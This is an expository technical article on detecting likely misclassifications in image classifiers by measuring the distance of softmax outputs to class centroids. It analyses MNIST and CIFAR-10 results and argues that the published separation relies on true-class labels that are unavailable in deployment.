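# Flagging likely misclassifications in image classifiers by distance to class centroids

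## What the method does, and the ideas it needs

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. It returns an answer for every picture, including those it gets wrong and those showing things not on the list. Flagging by distance to class centroids adds a check on each answer. For each class, the check stores the average, or centroid, of the vectors that the network computed for correctly classified examples. It then measures the distance between a new picture's vector and the centroid of the predicted class. If the distance is too large, it flags the prediction as possibly wrong, withholds it, and passes the picture to a person or another system. Adding the check requires no retraining and very little computation. It is harder to establish whether the check finds errors any better than the confidence score that the classifier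 already supplies.

### From picture to prediction

Sikar, Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *When to Accept Automated Predictions and When to Defer to Human Judgment?*, tried the method on a network small enough to follow from end to end. It takes a greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, 28 by 28 pixels. Two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, turn the pixels into a set of pattern maps, and the next layer condenses those maps into 128 numbers. These 128 numbers are the penultimate features. The last layer computes ten weighted sums of them, one for each digit, and these sums are the class scores, or logits. The softmax function then turns the scores z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that sum to one:

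pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

With three classes and scores of 5, 3 and 0, the softmax output is (0.876, 0.118, 0.006). The classifier predicts the class with the largest entry, here the first. That entry, 0.876, is the softmax confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

The method first runs the labelled training pictures through the network, keeps those the network classified correctly, and averages their vectors within each class. The average for class k is the class centroid cₖ. The vector can be the softmax output, as in the work of Sikar and colleagues, or the penultimate features. For a new picture x with vector v(x) and predicted class ŷ, the method then computes the predicted-class distance, in the simplest case the straight-line distance ‖v(x) − c_ŷ‖. If the first class in the example has the centroid (0.97, 0.02, 0.01), the picture lies √(0.094² +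 0.098² + 0.004²) ≈ 0.136 away from it. The method flags the picture if this distance is at least the threshold for the predicted class. Sikar and colleagues set each threshold at the smallest distance among misclassified examples (the smallest-error threshold), so that every accepted prediction should be right.

One can also measure the distance from a picture to the centroid of its correct class. This true-class distance requires the correct label, so it can be computed in experiments but not in deployment.

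Most of the evidence on the method comes from two public datasets of labelled images. MNIST has 60,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 colour images for training and 10,000 for testing, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

### Why a classifier needs a second check

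Softmax confidence is a poor estimate of the probability that a classification is correct. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that their networks' average confidence on misclassified test images was 86% for MNIST and 80% for CIFAR-10. The MNIST network's average confidence on random noise was 91%. They attribute these high values to the exponential in the softmax formula, which turns a modest lead in the scores into a large lead in the output. In the three-class example, raising the top score from 5 to 7 raises the confidence from 0.876 to 0.981. The exact percentages would differ for other networks.

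In the same experiments, however, wrong predictions tended to have lower confidence than correct ones, even when both were high. A score can therefore rank predictions sensibly by how likely they are to be wrong, even if it is useless as a probability. Centroid distance is not meant to be a probability, so we can judge it only by how well it ranks predictions.

A classifier with a reject option can decline to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides it into a predictor, which names the class, and a rejector, which accepts or withholds the answer. The centroid check is a dependent rejector in the paper's terms, because it uses what the predictor computed for the picture. One can add such a rejector to an existing network, but it can be no better than the score it relies on.

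Whether to accept a prediction or defer it to a human depends on the cost of each. Suppose a wrong answer costs 100 units and a human check costs 10. Accepting a prediction that has probability p of being right costs 100 × (1 − p) on average, so deferring is cheaper whenever p is below 0.9. This rule, a cut-off on the largest class probability, goes back to *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957). *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) derived the general relation between the errors that remain and the predictions deferred. For a given error rate, no other rule defers fewer predictions than this cut-off.

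That guarantee depends on knowing the true class probabilities. Softmax outputs only estimate them; if the estimates were exact, a centroid distance could never improve on softmax confidence. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class instead. A second score, or per-class thresholds like those of Sikar and colleagues, can therefore be justified only by errors in the softmax probabilities.

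### Measuring a check: ten pictures, two errors

Suppose a network has labelled ten pictures as the same digit, eight of them correctly. The table lists the pictures in order of predicted-class distance. The last two columns show the coverage and accepted error rate if one accepts the picture in that row and every picture above it. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted. The accepted error rate, which papers call selective risk, is the share of accepted predictions that are wrong.

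| Picture | Distance | Prediction | Coverage | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | right | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | right | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | right | 30% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | right | 40% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.09 | right | 50% | 0 |
| 6 | 0.15 | right | 60% | 0 |
| 7 | 0.30 | wrong | 70% | 1/7 = 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.42 | right | 80% | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| 9 | 0.55 | right | 90% | 1/9 = 11.1% |
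| 10 | 0.80 | wrong | 100% | 2/10 = 20.0% |

A threshold of 0.60 flags only picture 10, which gives a coverage of 90% and an accepted error rate of 11.1%. The smallest-error threshold is 0.30, the distance of picture 7. It flags four pictures and leaves no errors among the six it accepts, but it also withholds pictures 8 and 9, which were classified correctly. These two pictures are the overlap, meaning the correct predictions at or beyond the smallest-error threshold.

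Both results depend on the threshold. Judging the ordering itself requires a measure that covers all thresholds at once. Plain accuracy is unsuitable because errors are rare. Sikar and colleagues' MNIST network classified 98.46% of the test images correctly, so a check that never flagged anything would also be right 98.46% of the time.

Hendrycks and Gimpel use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. In the example, two errors and eight correct predictions make 16 pairs. Of the two errors, picture 7 lies farther out than six of the correctly classified pictures and picture 10 lies farther out than all eight, so the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. A random order would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect order would give 1.

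The AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all levels of coverage. Here it is the average of the last column, (0.143 + 0.125 + 0.111 + 0.200) / 10 ≈ 0.058. Lower is better, but the AURC cannot be zero if the network makes any errors, because full coverage accepts them all. With two errors in ten, a perfect order gives 0.031; with one error, it gives 0.010. Because the AURC depends on the network's accuracy as well as the quality of the ordering, it can compare two scores fairly only on the same network and the same pictures. It also rises sharply when wrong predictions have small distances. If the wrong prediction at picture 7 had the smallest distance of all ten, the AUROC would drop to 0.5 and the AURC would rise about fivefold, to 0.303.

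### Between two classes, or far from all of them

An image may deserve rejection because it lies between two known classes, like a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, or because it resembles nothing in the training data. Chow assumed that all classes are known in advance, so his rule covers only the first case. *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* (Dalitz, 2009) recounts how Dubuisson and Masson extended the scheme in 1993. They named Chow's rule ambiguity rejection and added distance rejection, for a pattern so far from the training examples that it probably belongs to no known class. Recent authors more often call this novelty rejection.

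Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, set the two rules side by side in equations. Ambiguity rejection applies when the largest class probability given the input, max P(ωⱼ|x), is too low. Distance rejection applies when the mixture density f(x) is too low, that is, when inputs like x hardly ever occur in any of the known classes. Bayes' rule connects the two:

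P(ωⱼ|x) = f(x|ωⱼ) P(ωⱼ) / f(x)

Dividing by f(x) makes the probabilities sum to one but discards the information about how unusual the input is. Take two equally common classes whose measurements follow bell curves with a spread of 1, centred at 0 and at 4. A measurement of 2 is equally likely to belong to either class, but it is not rare, since the density there is about a quarter of its peak. A measurement of 20 belongs to the second class with near certainty by Bayes' rule, but the density there is below 10⁻⁵⁶. Ambiguity rejection therefore rejects the measurement of 2 and accepts the measurement of 20, while distance rejection accepts 2 and rejects 20. This is why Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, find distance-based scores easier to work with than probabilities when a system must tell the two situations apart.

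Boatas and colleagues wanted both rules because they had sensor readings from only two catalytic converters, one fresh and one aged to the legal emission limit, as ageing more on a test bench cost too much. A half-worn converter matched neither. They rejected a reading as ambiguous when neither class reached a probability of 0.7, and as unknown when the density fell below 0.02. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) separates the same two cases with a newer technique, conformal prediction, which returns the set of labels that remain plausible for an input at a chosen error level. In a two-class problem, a set with both labels signals ambiguity and an empty set signals novelty.

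Ambiguity and novelty also have different causes. Hendrickx and colleagues attribute ambiguity to classes that overlap in the chosen measurements and to models too simple for the true boundary, and say that more training data may not help with either. Novelty comes from gaps in the training set, broken sensors, deliberate manipulation, or changes in the world since training. Ordinary test images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 come from the same collections as the training images, so most errors on them should come from ambiguity. The errors that Sikar and colleagues report are consistent with this. Their networks mistook an 8 for a 6 or a 9, a cat for a dog, and a truck for an automobile.

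Distance to a single centroid measures novelty more directly. Dalitz shows that the average squared distance from a point to a set of training examples equals its squared distance to their mean plus a constant. Ranking pictures by distance to a class centroid therefore gives the same order as ranking them by average squared distance to that class's examples. The ranking does not depend on the rival class. Suppose that, in a space of two features, the cat centroid lies at (0, 0) and the dog centroid at (4, 0). A picture at (2, 0) is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and its distance from the cat centroid is 2. An odd-looking but unmistakable cat at (0, 3) is at distance 3, so the check would flag it first.

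The entries of a softmax output, by contrast, must sum to one, so an image can be far from the predicted class's centroid only if the classifier assigns probability to other classes. A large distance therefore mostly indicates ambiguity. The check can miss noise classified with 91% confidence or more, because the softmax output for such noise can be close to a centroid. The kind of input the check rejects depends a good deal on which vector one averages.

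### Where the idea came from

For deep networks, the line of work behind the method begins with OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016) to reject pictures of unknown classes. For each class, they averaged the class scores of the correctly classified training pictures to get a mean activation vector. (They call this layer the penultimate one, but it holds the class scores, not the features that come before them.) They then fitted a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances from each mean. The fitted distribution converts a new picture's distance into a probability that it is an outlier. OpenMax uses this probability to adjust the scores of the top few classes and adds an "unknown" class. Bendale and Boult acknowledged that a single mean does not capture fine differences between classes, so a picture of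 a hammerhead altered to pass for a great white shark would not be rejected. They also kept a threshold on uncertainty alongside the distance. A confidence score based on distances followed in 2017. Two more methods appeared in 2018: the Trust Score, which compares the distance to the predicted class with the distance to the nearest other class, and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the spread of the features. In 2024 Sikar and colleagues averaged softmax outputs instead of class scores. They knew of no earlier work that used distance to a centroid of softmax outputs to decide when to trust a prediction.

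## Building centroids from softmax outputs

Sikar and colleagues store the ten softmax probabilities, the true class and the predicted class for every training picture. They average the probabilities of the correctly classified pictures in each class, which gives a 10 × 10 table with one centroid per row. They then refine the centroids with K-means, a clustering algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest centroid, moves each centroid to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. After this one-time setup, the check measures Euclidean (straight-line) distance and needs only the 100 numbers in the table and a threshold for each class. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde, 2025) uses the same procedure and adds an account of its geometry.

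Excluding misclassified images noticeably affects the centroids even when the network is accurate. On MNIST, it removes 926 of the 60,000 images, including 270 eights. The outputs for these eights lie an average of 1.02 from the centroid of the eights. Including them could move that centroid by up to 270 × 1.02 / 5,851 ≈ 0.047, whereas half of the correctly classified eights lie within 0.036 of it.

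### The two networks

The MNIST classifier is a small convolutional network with 206,922 trainable parameters. Its two convolutional layers have 16 and 32 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels. After each layer, the network sets negative values to zero and keeps only the largest value in every 2 by 2 block. The layer that reduces the resulting maps to 128 penultimate features holds 200,832 of the parameters. Sikar and colleagues trained the network for ten passes through the data, using stochastic gradient descent with batches of 64 images and an initial step size of 0.01. This took about five minutes on a desktop computer with a six-core processor. The text of the 2024 paper gives accuracies of 98.38% in training and 98.46% in testing, but its tables count 59,074 correct predictions among the 60,000 training images and 9,838 among the 10,000 test images, so the two percentages should be swapped.

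For CIFAR-10, Sikar and colleagues used a Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them together. The model has 86.4 million parameters, over 400 times as many as the digit network, and had already been trained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million labelled images. They fine-tuned it (continued its training on the new task) for three passes through the CIFAR-10 training images, which took an hour and a quarter on a rented graphics processor. The model works on images of 224 by 224 pixels in patches of 16 by 16, so the small CIFAR-10 images have to be enlarged first. The paper states a test accuracy of 99.04%, but its table adds up to 9,873 correct predictions out of 10,000, or 98.73%.

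The CIFAR-10 training figures also differ between the two papers. The 2024 tables list 42,351 correct training predictions. The 2025 paper covers all 50,000 training images and reports 197 correct predictions for every wrong one. The training procedure cropped and flipped images at random, which may have made them harder to classify when the authors collected the 2024 outputs.

### Points on a simplex

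With three classes, the possible softmax outputs form a triangle whose corners are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). With ten classes, they form a nine-dimensional simplex, a generalisation of the triangle that has ten corners. An output at a corner gives one class a probability of 1, and the output at the centre gives every class 0.1.

The squared distance between two outputs p and q is Σpᵢ² + Σqᵢ² − 2Σpᵢqᵢ. Each of the first two sums is at most 1, and the last cannot be negative, so two outputs are at most √2 ≈ 1.414 apart, however many classes there are, and only two different corners are that far apart.

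Sikar and colleagues measured the distances between all 45 pairs of MNIST centroids and found values from 1.368 to 1.402, with a mean of 1.389. The corners are √2, or about 1.414, apart, so the centroids lie close to them. If each centroid has a probability of 1 − ε for its own class and ε is divided evenly among the others, two centroids are √2 × (1 − 10ε/9) apart, and the mean distance implies an ε of about 0.016. On this estimate, the network's average confidence in its correct predictions is about 98%. Training moves the centroids toward the corners because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct class approaches 1.

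A centroid cannot lie exactly at a corner, because some of the outputs in the average are less than fully certain. Its distance from the corner depends on the class. The median distance of correctly classified training pictures from their centroid is 0.008 for sixes and 0.036 for eights. Most of these outputs are close to the corner, so the medians roughly equal the centroids' distances from it. An eight classified with complete certainty therefore lies about 0.036 from its centroid, farther than some eights with a confidence of 0.97. This affects only very confident predictions and makes little difference to which pictures to flag.

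Among the training outputs, 91.8% for MNIST and 98.8% for CIFAR-10 lie within 0.05 of the predicted class's centroid. Sikar and colleagues also divide the counts by the volume of a ten-dimensional ball to get densities as high as 2.2 × 10¹⁷. Those densities are hard to interpret because softmax outputs occupy only a nine-dimensional surface, and near a corner most of the ball lies outside the simplex.

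### Distance as rescaled confidence

Placing the centroid exactly at corner k makes it possible to work out what the distance measures. The centroid then has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere, so

d² = (1 − pₖ)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ pⱼ² = 1 − 2pₖ + Σⱼ pⱼ²

where the last sum runs over all ten classes. If k is the predicted class, pₖ is the softmax confidence. Let r = 1 − pₖ be the probability left over for the other nine classes. The sum of their squares is smallest when they share r equally, which gives r²/9, and largest when one rival has all of it, which gives r². The distance therefore lies between two multiples of r:

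1.054 × (1 − pₖ) ≤ d ≤ 1.414 × (1 − pₖ)

The factors are √(10/9) and √2. Both limits can occur when the confidence is at least one half:

| Softmax confidence | Smallest distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| 0.95 | 0.053 | 0.071 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.141 |
| 0.70 | 0.316 | 0.424 |
| 0.50 | 0.527 | 0.707 |

When the confidence pₖ is below one half, no other class can hold all the remaining probability, because that class would then be the predicted one. Since no probability exceeds pₖ, the squares of all the probabilities sum to at most pₖ, so d² is at most 1 − pₖ. With ten classes, pₖ is at least 0.1, so the predicted-class distance cannot exceed √0.9 ≈ 0.95. Only the distance to the centroid of a class that the network did not predict can be larger.

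For a centroid exactly at its corner, a distance of 0.05 corresponds to a confidence between 0.953 and 0.965. A threshold of 0.05 therefore acts as an approximate confidence cut-off. The actual centroid of the eights lies farther inside its corner, so the same distance corresponds to a confidence of roughly 0.92 to 0.95.

The number of classes determines how much distance and confidence can differ. With two classes, there is only one other class, so d is exactly 1.414 × (1 − pₖ) and ranks pictures in the same order as confidence. With a thousand classes, the smallest possible ratio of d to 1 − pₖ drops to almost 1. With ten, distance and confidence can rank two pictures in opposite orders only if the larger value of 1 − pₖ is less than about 1.34 times the smaller.

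Sikar and colleagues published a training image of a six, number 35537, that the network classified with a confidence of 0.993. Every other class received less than 0.004. The image's distance from the corner must therefore be between 0.007 and 0.009, about the same as the distance from the corner to the centroid of the sixes, and it would pass under both scores.

Image 8688 is also a six, but the network gave 0.495 to six and 0.491 to five. If we ignore the small remainder, the output's distance from the six corner is √(0.505² + 0.491²) ≈ 0.704, and from the five corner √(0.509² + 0.495²) ≈ 0.710. The published distances from the real centroids are slightly smaller, 0.697 for six and 0.696 for five, because the centroids lie inside the corners. The other eight centroids are about 1.2 away. Sikar and colleagues suggest answering "unknown" or "5 or 6" here instead of 6, though the confidence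 of 0.495 alone would justify the same conclusion.

### What K-means adds

The network correctly classified image 8688 as a six, with a probability 0.004 higher than that of five. But its output for the image is slightly closer to the centroid of the fives, because that centroid lies farther in from its corner than the centroid of the sixes does. K-means therefore assigns the image to the fives. Of the roughly 59,000 correct MNIST predictions, it reassigns only one other, image 22561, a six that it assigns to the eights.

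The geometry makes this close agreement between clustering and classification almost inevitable, although Sikar and colleagues take it as a sign that the clusters are a good proxy for confidence. The squared distance to corner k is 1 + Σpⱼ² − 2pₖ, and only the last term differs between corners. The nearest corner is therefore always that of the class with the largest probability, which is the class the network predicts. When the centroids are close to the corners, only near-ties can end up in another cluster.

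A similar result holds one layer earlier. *Softmax-based Classification is k-means Clustering* (Hess, Duivesteijn and Mocanu, 2020) proves that one can compute a point for each class from the last layer's weights such that the network always predicts the class whose point is nearest to the image's penultimate-layer features. The proof requires the number of features to be at least the number of classes minus one. These points may differ from the average features of each class.

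*The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2024) reports how far K-means moved each centroid. Seven moved by about 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. Those of the fives, sixes and eights moved by 0.00013, 0.00023 and 0.00014. These larger movements are more likely to be the result of the two images changing cluster than the cause, although the paper suggests they may explain the change. When one output at a distance of 0.696 joins 5,339 others, it moves their average by 0.696 / 5,340 ≈ 0.00013, which matches the movement reported for the fives.

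Moving a centroid by 0.00023 changes its distance to any point by at most 0.00023. The check also takes the predicted class from the network rather than the clusters, so leaving out K-means has no practical downside for a network like this one.

### How the remaining probability is spread

Besides confidence, the distance depends mainly on how the network divides the remaining probability. At equal confidence, the distance is largest when a single other class has all of it. This can make the distance check and softmax confidence rank pictures differently. Suppose one picture has a confidence of 0.90 and a single other class has the remaining 0.10, while a second picture has a confidence of 0.87 and the remaining 0.13 is spread evenly over nine classes. Their distances from the corner are 0.141 and 0.137, so the first picture is more suspicious by distance, even though the second is more suspicious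 by softmax confidence.

A real centroid also contains a little information about which rival classes are common. If the centroid has 0.01 on a frequent rival and 0 on a rare one, an image with 0.3 on the frequent rival is closer to the centroid than an image with 0.3 on the rare one. At a confidence of 0.7, the two distances differ by only about 0.007 out of 0.42.

The distance treats one strong rival as more suspicious than doubt spread over many classes, which is not obviously right. Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is instead higher when the remaining probability is divided evenly. *DOCTOR* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2021) proposes a score for detecting misclassifications that also treats evenly spread doubt as more suspicious. It uses the same sum of squares as the distance formula, Σpⱼ², but flags a prediction when the sum is small.

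In tests by Granese and colleagues, this score did hardly any better than softmax confidence. Its AUROC was 0.940 against 0.938 on CIFAR-10 and 0.870 against 0.869 on CIFAR-100, and there was no difference on TinyImageNet or SVHN. Even the small gains are doubtful. They also tested a version based on (1 − pₖ)/pₖ, which must rank images exactly as confidence does, yet they reported an AUROC of 0.685 for it on CIFAR-10. The same ranking cannot have two AUROC values, so the way they computed the figures must have introduced an error far larger than 0.002. If the gain on CIFAR-10 is real, it suggests that centroid distance uses the spread in the wrong direction.

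As a comparison method in the same experiments, Granese and colleagues measured the Mahalanobis distance from a softmax output to the nearest class average, a precedent that Sikar and colleagues did not know of. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where outputs normally vary little. Its AUROC was 0.922 on CIFAR-10 and 0.826 on CIFAR-100, lower than that of confidence on both. The weighting is a plausible cause, since most outputs barely vary near the corners and small differences there would count heavily. Plain Euclidean distance has no such weighting and stays close to confidence.

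Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) had already used class averages of softmax outputs to detect unfamiliar inputs. Their paper, *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, introduced KL matching, which compares a new output with the average for each class using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *In or Out?* (2023) notes that the original method computed these averages on separate validation data, not on the training set.

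*Igeood* (2022) also computes a centroid for each class from the network's outputs, but it uses the Fisher–Rao distance, which is 2 arccos(Σ√(pᵢcᵢ)) for probability vectors p and c. If the centroid is exactly at corner k, this becomes 2 arccos(√pₖ), which depends only on confidence and not on how the remaining probability is spread across the other classes. Distance in a network's feature space is much less closely tied to confidence. *ShiftGuard* (2026) found a rank correlation of about 0.39 between the two.

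## True class or predicted class: reading the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results

If softmax distance is close to a rescaled confidence, it should separate correct from wrong predictions about as well as confidence does, usefully but with many exceptions. The results Sikar and colleagues published in 2024 look much better. On MNIST, the mean distance from the class centroid is between 0.01 and 0.06 for correct predictions, depending on the digit, and between 0.93 and 1.19 for wrong ones. Only 4 of 9,838 correct test predictions lie at or beyond the thresholds set by the nearest training errors. Most likely, these are distances to the centroid of the true class, which nobody knows when the classifier is in use.

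### The published distances

For each digit, Sikar and colleagues list the distances of correct and wrong predictions separately, always from the training-set centroids. These are the figures for the 60,000 training images, with the smallest-error threshold and the overlap in the last two columns:

| Digit | Correct | Wrong | Mean distance, correct | Mean distance, wrong | Smallest-error threshold | Overlap |
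|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,890 | 33 | 0.017 | 0.996 | 0.704 | 2 |
| 1 | 6,704 | 38 | 0.015 | 1.091 | 0.725 | 0 |
| 2 | 5,859 | 99 | 0.037 | 1.041 | 0.696 | 1 |
| 3 | 6,019 | 112 | 0.035 | 1.052 | 0.714 | 3 |
| 4 | 5,755 | 87 | 0.030 | 1.068 | 0.714 | 0 |
| 5 | 5,339 | 82 | 0.030 | 1.057 | 0.707 | 5 |
| 6 | 5,884 | 34 | 0.015 | 1.049 | 0.707 | 2 |
| 7 | 6,199 | 66 | 0.030 | 1.013 | 0.696 | 2 |
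| 8 | 5,581 | 270 | 0.062 | 1.023 | 0.685 | 12 |
| 9 | 5,844 | 105 | 0.040 | 1.058 | 0.718 | 1 |

For CIFAR-10, the paper shows the distances as box plots and gives the overlap in a table. The totals for both datasets are:

| Images | Correct predictions | Overlap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, training | 59,074 | 28 | 0.05% |
| MNIST, test | 9,838 | 4 | 0.04% |
| CIFAR-10, training | 42,351 | 112 | 0.26% |
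| CIFAR-10, test | 9,873 | 4 | 0.04% |

Cats have the largest overlap on CIFAR-10, with 20 of 4,103 correct predictions in the training set and 2 of 973 in the test set. Automobiles have one in the training set and none in the test set.

From these figures, Sikar and colleagues conclude that predictions below the threshold are "expected to be 100% accurate". Apparently, a person would have to check only about one correct prediction in 2,500 unnecessarily. The test overlap is 0.04% on both datasets, with two kinds of network, and they regard this match as the best sign that the approach is consistent. But each percentage comes from only four images, so the underlying rate on either dataset could be between about 0.01% and 0.10%. The overlap rates on the two training sets also differ more than fivefold.

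The tables also contradict the claim of 100% accuracy. The smallest distance among misclassified test images is 0.710 for threes, 0.707 for fours and 0.697 for nines. All three are below the thresholds from the training set (0.714, 0.714 and 0.718), so at least three test errors would not be flagged.

The CIFAR-10 thresholds may also come from images that are harder to classify than those in the test set. If the training table covers all 50,000 images, the network misclassified 15% of them, compared with 1.3% of the test images.

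### Which centroid the distances refer to

The paper does not explicitly say whether it measures a misclassified image's distance to the centroid of its true class or of its predicted class. The pseudocode for the threshold takes an array with two columns, a distance and a "label", and finds the smallest distance for each label, but the label could be either class. The paper does not link to code that would show which one it is, so the answer has to be inferred, though the evidence for MNIST is strong.

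The counts in the table show that Sikar and colleagues grouped the images by true class. The row for zero has 5,890 correct and 33 wrong predictions, which add up to 5,923, the number of zeros in the MNIST training set. The row for eight adds up to 5,851, the number of eights. All ten training totals and all ten test totals match the dataset's label counts. If the rows grouped images by predicted class, each total would be the number of images the network assigned to that class, and all twenty would be extremely unlikely to match the label counts.

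The size of the distances proves that they are measured to the true class's centroid, which grouping by true label does not prove on its own. With ten classes, an output can be at most about 0.95 from the corner of the class it predicts, and the real centroids are close enough to the corners that this limit changes by only a few hundredths. The largest training error distance is at least 1.37 for every digit and reaches 1.40 for several, and even the average error distance exceeds 0.95 for all ten digits. These distances are too large to be measured to the predicted class's centroid. They also can't be distances to the cluster that K-means chose, because K-means chooses the nearest centroid, which is never farther away than the predicted class's centroid. The only remaining reading that fits the table is that a misclassified eight appears in the row for eight, with its distance from the centroid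 of the eights.

The evidence for CIFAR-10 is weaker. The network classified all 1,000 test frogs correctly, and the box plot of test errors has no entry for frogs. If the plot grouped errors by predicted class, that entry would be missing only if the network had also never mistaken another image for a frog. The discussion of the plot describes errors as far from the core cluster "of their true class". It would be odd if the authors had measured the two datasets differently, especially as they present the results as consistent.

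### Why the separation is almost automatic

Once the distance runs to the true class, a wide gap between correct and wrong predictions follows from the geometry of softmax outputs. Let t be the correct class, with its centroid again placed exactly at the corner. The squared distance from an output p is then

d² = (1 − pₜ)² + Σⱼ≠ₜ pⱼ²

Suppose the prediction is wrong. Then some other class k has a probability at least as large as pₜ, and we can drop every other term from the sum:

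d² ≥ (1 − pₜ)² + pₖ² ≥ (1 − pₜ)² + pₜ² = ½ + 2(pₜ − ½)² ≥ ½

Every misclassified image is therefore at least √½ ≈ 0.707 from its true class. The distance is that small only when the true class and one other class each have a probability of one half.

Now suppose the prediction is right and has a confidence above one half. The other classes share 1 − pₜ, so their squares sum to at most (1 − pₜ)², and

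d² ≤ 2(1 − pₜ)² < ½

Every correct prediction with a class probability above one half lies less than 0.707 from the true class's corner. All errors lie at least that far away. A correct prediction can too, but only if no class has a probability above one half.

The published thresholds, all between 0.685 and 0.725, are close to those expected from this argument. The differences between digits also partly reflect the positions of the centroids. The centroid of the eights lies about 0.036 inside its corner, so an output split evenly between eight and one other digit is only about 0.67 to 0.68 from it. The reported threshold for eights is 0.685. The centroid of the sixes is much nearer its corner, which puts an even split at about 0.70, and the reported threshold is 0.707. For both digits, the misclassified output nearest the centroid was split almost evenly between two digits.

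The small overlap has the same explanation. It consists mostly of correct predictions in which no class received more than half the probability, and these are rare for a network this accurate. The farthest correct prediction in the MNIST training set is a zero at a distance of 0.843. An output can be that far from its predicted class only if its confidence is about 0.3 or less.

Such a threshold nearly restates the argmax rule, by which the network predicts the class with the largest probability. Checking whether an output lies within 0.707 of its true class is therefore almost the same as checking whether the prediction is right. Computing the distance requires the true label, and anyone who has that label can compare it with the prediction directly.

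A classifier that picks a digit at random and always reports a confidence of 0.9 would show the same separation, although it is right only one time in ten. Its correct answers lie at most 0.141 from the corner of their true class and its wrong answers at least 1.27, so the two groups do not overlap. In use, the distance has to be measured from the corner of the predicted class, and every answer lies between 0.105 and 0.141 from that corner, whether it is right or wrong. The results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 therefore agree because the same geometry applies to any softmax output, and their agreement is not evidence that the check would work on a third dataset.

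### The same errors without labels

In deployment, the true class is unknown, so the check can only measure distance to the centroid of the predicted class. Suppose the network assigns 0.99 confidence to a wrong digit. Its output lies about 1.40 from the correct digit's centroid, which is close to the maximum distance between softmax outputs. But it lies only about 0.014 from the predicted digit's centroid, a distance similar to that of a typical correct prediction.

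When the correct class has all the remaining probability, the two distances from the corners always add up to √2. Whatever one gains, the other loses:

| Confidence in the wrong class | True-class distance | Predicted-class distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.721 | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.849 | 0.566 |
| 0.80 | 1.131 | 0.283 |
| 0.90 | 1.273 | 0.141 |
| 0.99 | 1.400 | 0.014 |

A threshold of 0.70 would flag every row if distance is measured to the true class's centroid, but none if it is measured to the predicted class's centroid. With corner centroids and a threshold of 0.707, a check that uses the predicted class accepts every prediction with confidence above 0.5, whether it is right or wrong.

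The 2024 tables therefore make the method look best on the most dangerous errors. A large true-class distance means that the network strongly favoured a wrong class, and such errors are the hardest to catch without labels. Among the test results, the misclassified fives seem to be the best separated, with a mean distance of 1.19 from the centroid of the fives. The median distance of these nine errors is 1.30, which implies that the network gave a wrong digit a probability of roughly 0.9. One misclassified training six lies 1.4015 from the centroid of the sixes, which requires a confidence of about 0.99 in another digit.

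In their 2025 paper, Sikar and colleagues do measure distance to the predicted class's centroid, and the separation disappears. The MNIST network appears to be the same one, since the reported ratio of 64 correct predictions to each error fits the earlier counts of 59,074 correct predictions and 926 errors. Of the 60,000 training images, 75 lie between 0.7 and 0.8 from the predicted class's centroid. One more lies farther out, presumably the correctly classified zero at 0.843. Even if all 76 were errors, a threshold of 0.7 would miss at least nine in ten errors.

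The first version of the 2025 paper gives the actual split as 50 errors and 26 correct predictions. A check at 0.70 would therefore let through 876 of the 926 errors, or 95%. Accuracy on the accepted predictions would be 98.54% rather than the expected 100%, compared with 98.46% with no check.

The CIFAR-10 results are no better. The 2025 figures imply about 250 errors among the 50,000 training images, but at most five images, correctly classified or not, lie at or beyond 0.7, so at least 98% of the errors would go unflagged.

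The 2024 threshold of 0.707 is lenient enough that the check would accept image 8688, the near-tie between six and five, as a six, although Sikar and colleagues would prefer the answer "unknown". The image's distance from the centroid of the sixes is 0.697, which is below the threshold.

### Recomputing the threshold

Applying the smallest-error rule to predicted-class distances would make the thresholds usable in deployment but push them towards zero. The rule would group the training errors by the class the network chose, measure each error's distance from that class's centroid, and take the smallest distance in each group as the threshold. Of the 926 MNIST training errors, 87 lie within 0.05 of the predicted class's centroid. A single error with 0.99 confidence would lower its predicted class's threshold to around 0.01 or 0.02.

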